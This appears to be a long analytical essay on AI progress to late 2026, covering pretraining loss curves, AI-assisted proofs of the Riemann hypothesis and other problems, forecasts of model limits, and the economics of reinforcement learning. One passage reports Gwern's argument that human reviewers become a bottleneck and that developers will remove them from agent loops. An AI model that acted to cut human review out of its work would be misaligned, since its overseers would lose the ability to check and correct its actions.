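The timing at different companies supports this reading. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI, rather than because AI agents were helping to build AI, which is the explanation many people give.

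Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress comes from outside prediction, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so a little over half of the progress (the plausible range is 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in prediction. The release date stands in for everything else that changed, including better reinforcement learning and distillation from stronger models. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

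A flat line on OpenAI's chart doesn't mean that its pretraining research had stalled. The chart plots progress over time, and Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against the computation used in training. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it charged a sixth of GPT-4's original price for reading text. If the price reflects the cost, OpenAI was getting about the same loss from a much cheaper model, so it had used its pretraining gains to cut costs instead of lowering the loss. The flat years are therefore poor evidence that the base model could not have improved, though they are good evidence that other training can add a great deal to a base model that has stopped improving.

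### The fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss then began to drop quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, nine months of the new progress would have taken more than five years. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

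By this measure, OpenAI's plateau in prediction is over. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If loss kept falling at METR's rate, OpenAI would reach that range in three or four months. But the scaling law predicts that the decline will slow, and outsiders can't tell how much further the loss can fall because they don't know the value of $E$ for OpenAI's code.

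In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) gives the simplest explanation for the change. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up, and trained a series of larger models on computing power it already had. The timing fits, since Spud and GPT-6.2 seem to be five or six months apart and outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is what happened.

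If gw is right, the steep fall is partly delayed improvement. When a company delays improvement, it gets a flat stretch followed by a drop, instead of the straight line it would get by spreading the same improvement evenly over four years. In that case, the average over the whole period would be a better guide to the future than the slope since February.

Better algorithms are the other likely cause. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each. Outsiders had assumed much more. Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so fast that a model's loss is now a better indicator of its ability than the size of its training run. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has changed the constants more than it has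 raised $N$ and $D$. This also weakens the argument that the supply of text limits models, because the same text lasts longer when models learn more from each token.

The two explanations overlap, because the ideas OpenAI had saved up would have included better algorithms. Neither explanation requires AI systems to have sped up the research. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

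### Is the drop real?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart may be an artefact of how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Several things could distort such a chart, and not all in the same direction.

One possible distortion comes from the way models cut text into tokens. OpenAI moved to a larger list of tokens with GPT-4o. A larger list usually means fewer and longer tokens, each harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Suppose the new list needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal about 0.86 per old one, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91. It isn't known whether OpenAI corrected for this. An uncorrected change in 2024 would make the early years look flatter than they were, and so exaggerate the break. A change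 of tokens could produce a fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed the list again in a way that made tokens shorter.

OpenAI also admits that its test set is small, which makes it less representative of code in general. But every model is tested on the same text, so an unusual file affects all of them. A small sample is more likely to put individual models slightly out of order than to create a steady fall over several releases.

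Ord objects more specifically to the choice of code as the test. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they might have improved more on this test than on text as a whole. Ivanov measured his open models on code, web pages and a third mixture, and got about the same result each time. This suggests that code is a reasonable yardstick in general, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI in particular shifted its training towards code in 2026. Ivanov's test also doesn't address the possibility that OpenAI's own models wrote some of the code in the test set. Later models from the same family might predict that code more easily because it resembles their own output.

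The best check is data from a second company. Within two weeks, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic uses different text and units, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. 机器之心 gives the values.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
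| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Most capable internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and no faster, at about 0.017 a year, from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, although 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. Fable 5.2, the most capable released model, has a lower loss of 0.237, but the rate since Mythos Preview doubles, to about 0.043 a year, only when the line ends with the November internal model. Internal models can appear on the chart before a comparable model goes on sale. One from August already had a loss of 0.238, about the same as Fable 5.2. This earlier timing alone steepens a line that is made mostly of released models but ends with internal ones.

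The internal models also improved quickly from one to the next, from 0.238 to 0.225 in three months, so the acceleration may well be real, but the evidence for it is only three data points. According to Techkoll, METR similarly judges that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR adds that this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's barely fell.

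Small differences in loss at both companies should be interpreted cautiously. Kaplan points out that a developer can change the loss by adjusting the last phase of pretraining or adding a second training objective, without making the finished model worse. Such changes could explain differences of about 0.01, but they are a poor explanation for a fall of 0.15 that coincided with large gains in ability.

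Anthropic's record therefore supports the view that prediction is still improving, and is much weaker evidence of a sudden break. It also fits gw's account, since a company that had kept up with pretraining would have had less to catch up on.

### Why other measures show no break

A sevenfold acceleration should show up in other measures. METR expected base-model loss to be related to at least some aspects of intelligence, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed direction when OpenAI's loss did.

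Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much use they make of the tokens they write. A model that reasons well over thousands of tokens can score highly even if its base model predicts no better than its predecessor's. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so either kind of progress can raise their scores, while only better prediction lowers loss. Pachocki likewise notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

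o3 improved on GPT-4o by making better use of output tokens, with almost no gain in prediction. If OpenAI's gains before 2026 came mainly from better use of output tokens, and its later gains came more from prediction, the indices could have kept rising steadily while the loss curve bent sharply.

METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and presents this one as a possible explanation. The explanation's weak point is that, for the indices to show no break, the second kind of progress must have slowed at about the time the first sped up, and by about enough to offset it. This could have happened, because a company has a limited number of researchers and chips and tends to move them to whatever is working best. But more simply, the two curves could have different shapes without any such offset, because a fall of 0.01 in loss may not correspond to the same number of points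 at 0.90 as at 0.76, and the indices have their own units, which depend on how the benchmarks were combined.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving OpenAI's older and newer models the same tasks and the same small limit on output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, ability measured this way should be nearly flat until early 2026 and then rise steeply, as the loss curve would suggest. If it rises as steadily as the ECI does, differences in the use of output tokens don't explain why the ECI shows no break.

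## How have predictions of a limit fared?

To score a forecast about the limits of language models, we need to know what it rules out and which kind of training it covers. LeCun's forecast of January 2022 gave both. He told Lex Fridman that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that no text explains this because everyone already knows it. He said a machine that learned only from text would therefore never know it, even a "GPT-5000".

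The forecast failed quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, but that stage is unlikely to have taught it about tables, since it barely changed the model's average score on multiple-choice exams, from 73.7% to 74.0% in OpenAI's technical report. GPT-4 could also read images, but ChatGPT's first model, which worked only with text, could already answer simple questions of this kind.

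LeCun assumed that a predictor can learn only facts that somebody has written down. But people often write about trays of drinks and luggage on carts, and a model predicts those passages better if it has learned that objects move with whatever carries them.

### Had language models discovered anything?

By 2025 the argument had shifted to whether language models could make discoveries. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, Cole Wyeth (2025) wrote that they had never done anything important. Wyeth said that although they had memorised more than any person could, they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. Patel had been asking guests on his podcast about the same lack of discoveries.

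One reply described a chemist who could not get a step in a synthesis to work. A language model suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea online afterward. Such stories could not easily settle the debate, because nobody can search everything a model has read. Another participant wanted to see models create interesting new concepts. They would also have accepted an old one, such as Georg Cantor's diagonal argument about infinite sets, if a model had reached it without learning it from people.

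The chemist's difficulty doesn't arise with famous open problems, because mathematicians would have known the answer if it had been in the training text. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026. That was about fifteen months after Wyeth's post.

| 2026 | Problem | AI system |
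|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős unit distance conjecture | an OpenAI model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, disproved | Claude Fable 5 |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | an internal OpenAI model |
| October | hundreds of results released together | OpenAI |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | an internal Anthropic model |
| December | invariant subspace problem | an internal Anthropic model |

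Wyeth's claim about theorems was therefore right when he made it and out of date by the middle of the next year.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, a simple formula predicts the number of primes below any large number very accurately. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

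Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had tried to resolve the hypothesis and failed, but had raised the share of the zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof.

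On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Several independently written checkers accepted it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community and the volunteers who maintain its library of mathematics said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

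Alpöge had a large part in the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) describes the suggestion. In the 1960s, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a similar statement for certain curves, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of that repetition, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing tool that carries highly symmetric functions from one setting to another.

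Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. He hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, draws the opposite lesson from the same collaboration. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) writes that current AI could not have done it alone, and that a system with general intelligence would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. He is right that this proof doesn't show what Claude can do without an expert. But it also doesn't show that Claude needed one, because nobody has reported running the same model without guidance. OpenAI's October release makes guidance look less necessary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*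 (Torres, 2026) includes a summary of *Quanta Magazine*'s reporting that puts the release at 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Williams counts 706 significant results.

The proof's originality is harder to judge. In March, Tao told Patel that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between areas that nobody had connected. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method are both old, so Claude's suggestion looks more like a new link. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early reading, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in neighbouring fields. A model that has read every specialist is well placed to make such links. This is the second of the routes by which Abreu and colleagues showed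 that an imitator can outperform its sources. But choosing the right link among an enormous number of useless ones is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight.

Nobody can yet explain the argument from beginning to end. Marcus cites its length, 250,000 pages in prose, as a reason to doubt that it is innovative. According to Landymore, Alpöge has since said that the figure was a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, most of which he thinks will turn out to be unnecessary.

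### A counterexample in five pages

The answer to the invariant subspace problem was much shorter. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors, as a matrix does, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space that the operator maps into itself. In finite-dimensional space with complex numbers, every matrix has an eigenvector, and the line through it is an invariant subspace. In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvector. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

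On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers. By that account, people posed the question and checked the answer but did not steer the search the way Alpöge had.

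Mathematicians already had good reason to look for a counterexample, because Per Enflo had built one in the 1970s for Banach spaces, a wider class that includes Hilbert spaces. His methods did not carry over to Hilbert spaces. Claude had this precedent, but it still found a counterexample for Hilbert spaces, which specialists had failed to do for about fifty years.

A counterexample is also a good target for AI, because it may be hard to find but easy to check. A counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture too. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Alpöge, and Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the World Cup final.

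### What the proofs refute

In 2021, a group of critics described language models as "stochastic parrots" that produce likely sequences of words without understanding their meaning. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) made a joke of this claim about the models' limits in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Some readers missed the irony and scolded Aaronson for insulting the models.

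The proofs do refute a broad version of the parrot claim, that no language model can make an important discovery, whatever training it gets. One such discovery is enough to disprove it, regardless of which stage of training was responsible.

They don't refute the narrower claim that predicting human text alone can't lead to such a discovery, because Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. The company has disclosed very little about how it trained the model behind the Riemann proof, and Tao describes the model only as "an internal AI model". Silver and Sutton, who argued for learning from experience, would also have predicted the results of 2026.

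The results don't confirm the narrower claim either. Better prediction may explain much of the success, since OpenAI's first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics also had a much lower pretraining loss than GPT-4. A laboratory could test this by giving the base model behind one of these proofs a very large number of attempts at the same problem and using Lean to discard the failures. Lean would only select among the attempts, so any idea in a successful proof would have come from prediction. If the base model never succeeded and the finished model often did, reinforcement learning would have added something essential.

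### Does the skill carry over to other work?

In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable at the kinds of tasks they had trained on, but would not generalise much to subjects where answers are hard to verify. He doubted that longer chains of thought would let models solve mathematics. If they did, he wrote, he couldn't estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might be wrong.

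Many problems in mathematics remain open, but AI has gone much further there than his forecast suggested, so his own caveat applies at least in part. Yudkowsky takes a far more alarming view of the Riemann proof but puts the limit in nearly the same place. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as expecting the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. If he is right, a limit that confined AI to testable tasks would offer little protection. Williams raises the other possibility, that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

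Epoch AI tested six recent models on work of the second kind in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026. It drew the tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

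In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These results came three days before the announcement of the Riemann proof.

We would expect an imitator to reuse existing ideas, because a system that has learned which ideas usually follow from a question will tend to suggest them. But reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Yue and colleagues found that it narrowed the range of problems their models could solve. The models in Epoch AI's test were trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the test which one led them to reuse ideas.

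The training text can also explain why models settle for a first attempt. Published reports leave out most discarded drafts, so a model that imitates them has few examples of rewriting to learn from. Yet models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero do try again in mathematics, where doing so earns more reward. When a model writes a research report, it gets no signal that its first draft is poor, and its preference for its own output gives it even less reason to revise. This suggests that missing feedback is a large part of the problem, and that rewarding good second drafts in training might reduce it.

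The models' trouble with key findings could have a more ordinary cause, a lack of context. Epoch AI's staff know what their readers already believe and what the organisation has published, while an outsider with the same data would have to guess. A new employee might make the same mistakes for a few months before learning to avoid them. The models lack this kind of continual learning, which may explain part of their weakness.

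The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is also evidence against blaming imitation alone. Both companies start by training their models to predict text, yet one model is much closer to the standard. Something the companies do differently must matter a great deal, whether it is the choice of data, the later training or the tools around the model.

A useful follow-up would give the same models an expert's criticism after each draft. If they then reached the standard, they had the ability but lacked a way to judge their own work. If they kept rewording the same ideas, imitation would be a more likely explanation for their earlier failure.

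### Byrnes's billion-dollar company

Byrnes has made the most demanding forecast. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he wrote that AI systems were nowhere near being able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. He expects language models will never be able to do this, even with better tools, training on images and sound, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

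No language model is known to have founded such a company. This is weak support for Byrnes, because only about eighteen months have passed and hardly any human founders reach $1 billion a year that fast. Companies also need bank accounts and legally responsible people, so the law could stop a model that was otherwise capable. Smaller milestones would be better evidence. For example, a model running an online shop at a profit for a year without human correction would count against the forecast.

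In the other half of his forecast, Byrnes thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack and that researchers will eventually find. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. That design has barely changed since people lived on the savannah, yet people have since invented farming, science and computers. A person can work out how to operate a new kind of robot within hours, without any change to the brain's design.

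From this he guesses that a brain-like AI at human level would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. That would be a thousandth or less of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, between 0 and 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same progress at millions of person-years. He says such AI is "probably 5–25 years" away, so between about 2030 and 2050.

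This half of the forecast isn't due yet, so the record to December 2026 can't count for or against it. According to Byrnes, there would be very little to see until shortly before it came true, which makes it hard to test in advance but doesn't make it wrong. The argument from the brain shows that some algorithm can found companies, but not that language models can't, so one half of the forecast could turn out to be true without the other.

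The post uses the Riemann hypothesis to answer the objection that companies spending billions on AI would have found a much more powerful method if one existed. Byrnes wrote that nobody had claimed the million-dollar prize for proving the hypothesis, and that billions of dollars might not have changed that. A company with billions of dollars later used a language model to produce a proof. The example now fits the objection better than Byrnes's answer, though one case is little evidence of how long a new learning algorithm might stay undiscovered.

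### What Byrnes has revised

Byrnes has changed his wording more than his view. He has dropped the word "plateau", and in February 2026 he said that he had never had a firm opinion about how far language models would get with long tasks but, if pressed, would have guessed that they would do less than they now can. He attributed much of their success at programming to companies spending billions of dollars on specialised training data and practice tasks, and warned against assuming that other abilities would follow.

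He granted that a model might come up with an important new idea in mathematics when people already had everything needed to reach it. But he still didn't think a model could spend months building a whole field on that idea without changes to its weights.

The Riemann proof comes closer to this than anything before it. Maier reports that the archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, many times more than a context window could hold, and Claude and Alpöge assembled the argument in about six weeks. The archive served as a set of notes in which every entry was certain to be correct, which removes Byrnes's worry about accumulating errors. But most of the ingredients were number theory the model had learned in training, and an expert guided it. Byrnes also specified that he meant knowledge of the kind mathematicians built up from scratch "without proof assistants", so the proof doesn't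 contradict him.

He has offered one test that is much easier to run than the billion-dollar company test. He imagines spending a year inventing a complicated programming language, based on unfamiliar principles, and keeping all of it off the internet. He guesses that Claude Code would be worse at using the language than he was, though he isn't certain. Anyone who has such a language could run the test in an afternoon and repeat it with each new model.

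## Do profit and competition push developers beyond imitation?

If imitation has a limit, companies that sell AI have good reasons to look for a way past it. When a system does a job only as well as a person, its seller can't charge more than the person would, but that cap doesn't apply to a system that designs a drug no chemist could have designed. A company that stops improving its product can also lose customers to a rival that keeps improving its own. Because investors pay now for profits they expect later, a company can fund a better method years before anyone buys the results.

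Each step is plausible, but together they only give developers a reason to want more capable systems, not a reason to prefer a particular method. If training a larger model to predict text is the cheapest way to make a better product, the same incentives push a company towards imitation.

### Tools and agents

The writer Gwern Branwen made an early version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed building AI as a tool, which works out the best action and displays it, rather than as an agent, which carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes but doesn't drive the car.

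Gwern replied that drivers want to arrive, and that good directions are only a substitute. A person who has to approve every action also becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a task takes 54 minutes of computing and 6 minutes of human review. A computer a hundred times faster cuts the total from an hour to about six and a half minutes, and review now takes up 92% of that time. Any further speed-up has to come from removing the reviewer. Human players also became a limitation in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, sometimes slips of the mouse, decided more and more games.

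Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to study and visit situations that experts avoid. Recordings of experts leave those situations out, which causes the weakness that Ross and Bagnell found in imitators. One of his examples was AlphaGo, which learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman through self-play. He offered a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. Gwern acknowledged that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and that training an agent can take much more computation.

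Gwern's prediction about products has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says today's developers build agents because it "makes business sense". Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as further reading, instead expects narrow tools to win commercially. But even an agent can come from imitation alone. Gwern later remarked on how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after training only on text. One critic of Gwern's essay expected prediction to supply most of the intelligence and reinforcement learning to help turn it into action. Demand for agents therefore pushes developers beyond imitation only where reinforcement learning gives a better agent for the money.

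### When does a company switch?

Suppose a company wants a model to do a kind of office task that experts get right 90% of the time. Expert demonstrations cost $200 each, and training on $2 million worth, or 10,000 demonstrations, brings the model to 80%. Suppose also that halving the remaining gap to the experts takes four times as many demonstrations, which is the rate Foster and colleagues found for variable experts when the only reward comes at the end of the task.

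The company could instead buy tasks with automatic checks and train the model on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of such training. If the model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens in each, and the company could have sold those tokens at $15 per million, one training run costs $480 per task. Developers reuse tasks, and five runs cost $2,400 per task. If building each task and its checker costs another $1,000, the total for 2,000 tasks is $6.8 million. Suppose this training takes the model to 92%.

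| Target success rate | Cost with demonstrations | Cost with checked attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2 million | $6.8 million |
| 85% | $8 million | $6.8 million |
| 87.5% | $32 million | $6.8 million |
| 92% | out of reach | $6.8 million |

Demonstrations are cheaper up to a target of just under 85%. The example ignores the gains an imitator can make by averaging out its teachers' mistakes. Whether the company should aim higher depends on its market. Going to 92% instead of 80% costs an extra $4.8 million. If each percentage point brings in $300,000, the gain is only $3.6 million, and the company should keep using demonstrations. If a rival already offers 92% and would otherwise take away customers worth another $2 million, the gain rises to $5.6 million, and the company should switch.

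The automatic check keeps the second method cheap. Five runs on 2,000 tasks involve 640,000 attempts, and paying an expert $50 to grade each one would add $32 million. Imitation would then be cheaper for targets up to nearly 88%, which is close to the experts' level.

Erdil and his colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, so they gain if developers spend more on them. Their 64 attempts are four times the number that Guo and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With 16 attempts, the total falls to $3.2 million and the switch comes at about 82%. Erdil and his colleagues expected that within about a year developers would be paying a few thousand dollars to build each task. Chris Barber and JS Denain later interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare.

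In practice most developers need both methods, because a model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from a task it never completes. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Imitation usually gets a model to that level. One founder said that companies behind the leaders tend to buy tasks for supervised fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. The example leaves out this fixed setup cost, which can keep a smaller company using imitation for longer.

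### Where the money went

The largest developers did switch, but only in part. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that developers until recently spent about a hundred times as much on computation for pretraining as for all later training (post-training), for example $200 million and $2 million. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training spending at least as useful as tripling pretraining spending. In this example, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million rather than $400 million, so a dollar went about a hundred times further there. Epoch AI also estimated, very roughly, that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining.

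*AI in 2025* (2025), a review of the year, puts the advantage of post-training over pretraining at about 30 times "on the margin". The author presents the review as mostly subjective impressions and doesn't show a calculation. No single figure could hold for long anyway. If tripling either budget is equally useful, the advantage equals the ratio of the two budgets. For a company that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, the advantage is 100. It falls to 10 if the company cuts pretraining to $20 million, and disappears when the two budgets are equal. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months.

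OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to take less training computation than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this partly to competition. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and giving a model as large as GPT-4.5 the new kind of training would have taken too long. *AI in 2025* attributes it to the difficulty of serving very large models to customers with the chips then available. Epoch AI is less sure that this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one. Both explanations are about cost and time, and both could be true even if training models to predict text still worked. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, as saying that pretraining "isn't dead" and was waiting for reasoning to catch up.

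Developers also began to buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model tries out tasks. An imitation of Excel, for example, might come with hundreds of tasks and a program that compares each finished spreadsheet with a correct one. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling reinforcement learning* had described developers' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small. By September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to a report by The Information that Barber and Denain cite. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* counts more than 35 companies set up to sell them. A copy of a shopping or delivery website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

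The first environments were for programming and mathematics. Growth has since moved to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and one interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking. A founder said developers look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This supports the economic argument but also narrows it, because valuable work that nobody can score gets less money. Much of the office work also can't be improved once it is correct, so a company that trains a model to file expense reports is paying for speed and reliability at a human standard.

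Some of this spending still goes towards training models by imitation. Contrary Research reports that Mercor, which connects AI companies with more than 30,000 experts in fields such as medicine, law and banking, had reached $450 million in annualised revenue by October 2025. Its experts help build environments, but they also supply material for supervised fine-tuning. Developers also fine-tune models on successful runs from the environments. All of these sums are small compared with the cost of computing power. OpenAI's research and development computing cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and Barber and Denain give a projection of $19 billion for 2026.

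Patel thinks the purchases show low expectations. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that a company would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides if it expected them to soon automate AI research or learn on the job. He sees some sense in the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it separately. That reply works well for PowerPoint, but no developer can put the habits of one particular firm into training in advance. Karpathy also has doubts, but about the training method. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) quotes him as "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", although he had invested in Prime Intellect, an environment company. He may expect the practice tasks to outlast the current way of learning from them.

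In 2026, pretraining became a large source of improvement again, as OpenAI's falling loss showed. We would expect something like this from the arithmetic of the two budgets, because pretraining becomes competitive once a company has used up the cheap gains from post-training. Epoch AI had forecast in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship model would take more computation than GPT-4.5. But larger training runs don't fully explain the return to pretraining, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than about a quarter of the computation that *AI in 2025* estimates for GPT-4.5. Better algorithms had also lowered the cost of pretraining, which made it worth doing more of it. Profit seems to have pushed developers towards whichever method gave the most improvement per dollar at the time, and for part of 2026 that was imitation.

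### The price of learning from rewards

Toby Ord, who has also questioned OpenAI's loss figures, thinks reinforcement learning is too inefficient to replace pretraining as an engine of broad progress. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information each method gives a model. Late in pretraining, the model gets about 3 bits of new information from every token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, it writes a whole answer before it finds out anything, and the result then carries at most

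$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. This is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time and about 0.14 bits if it succeeds 2% of the time. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a long agent task of a million tokens gives at most a hundredth of that. Ord concludes that the new kind of training supplies between a thousand and a million times less information for the same computation.

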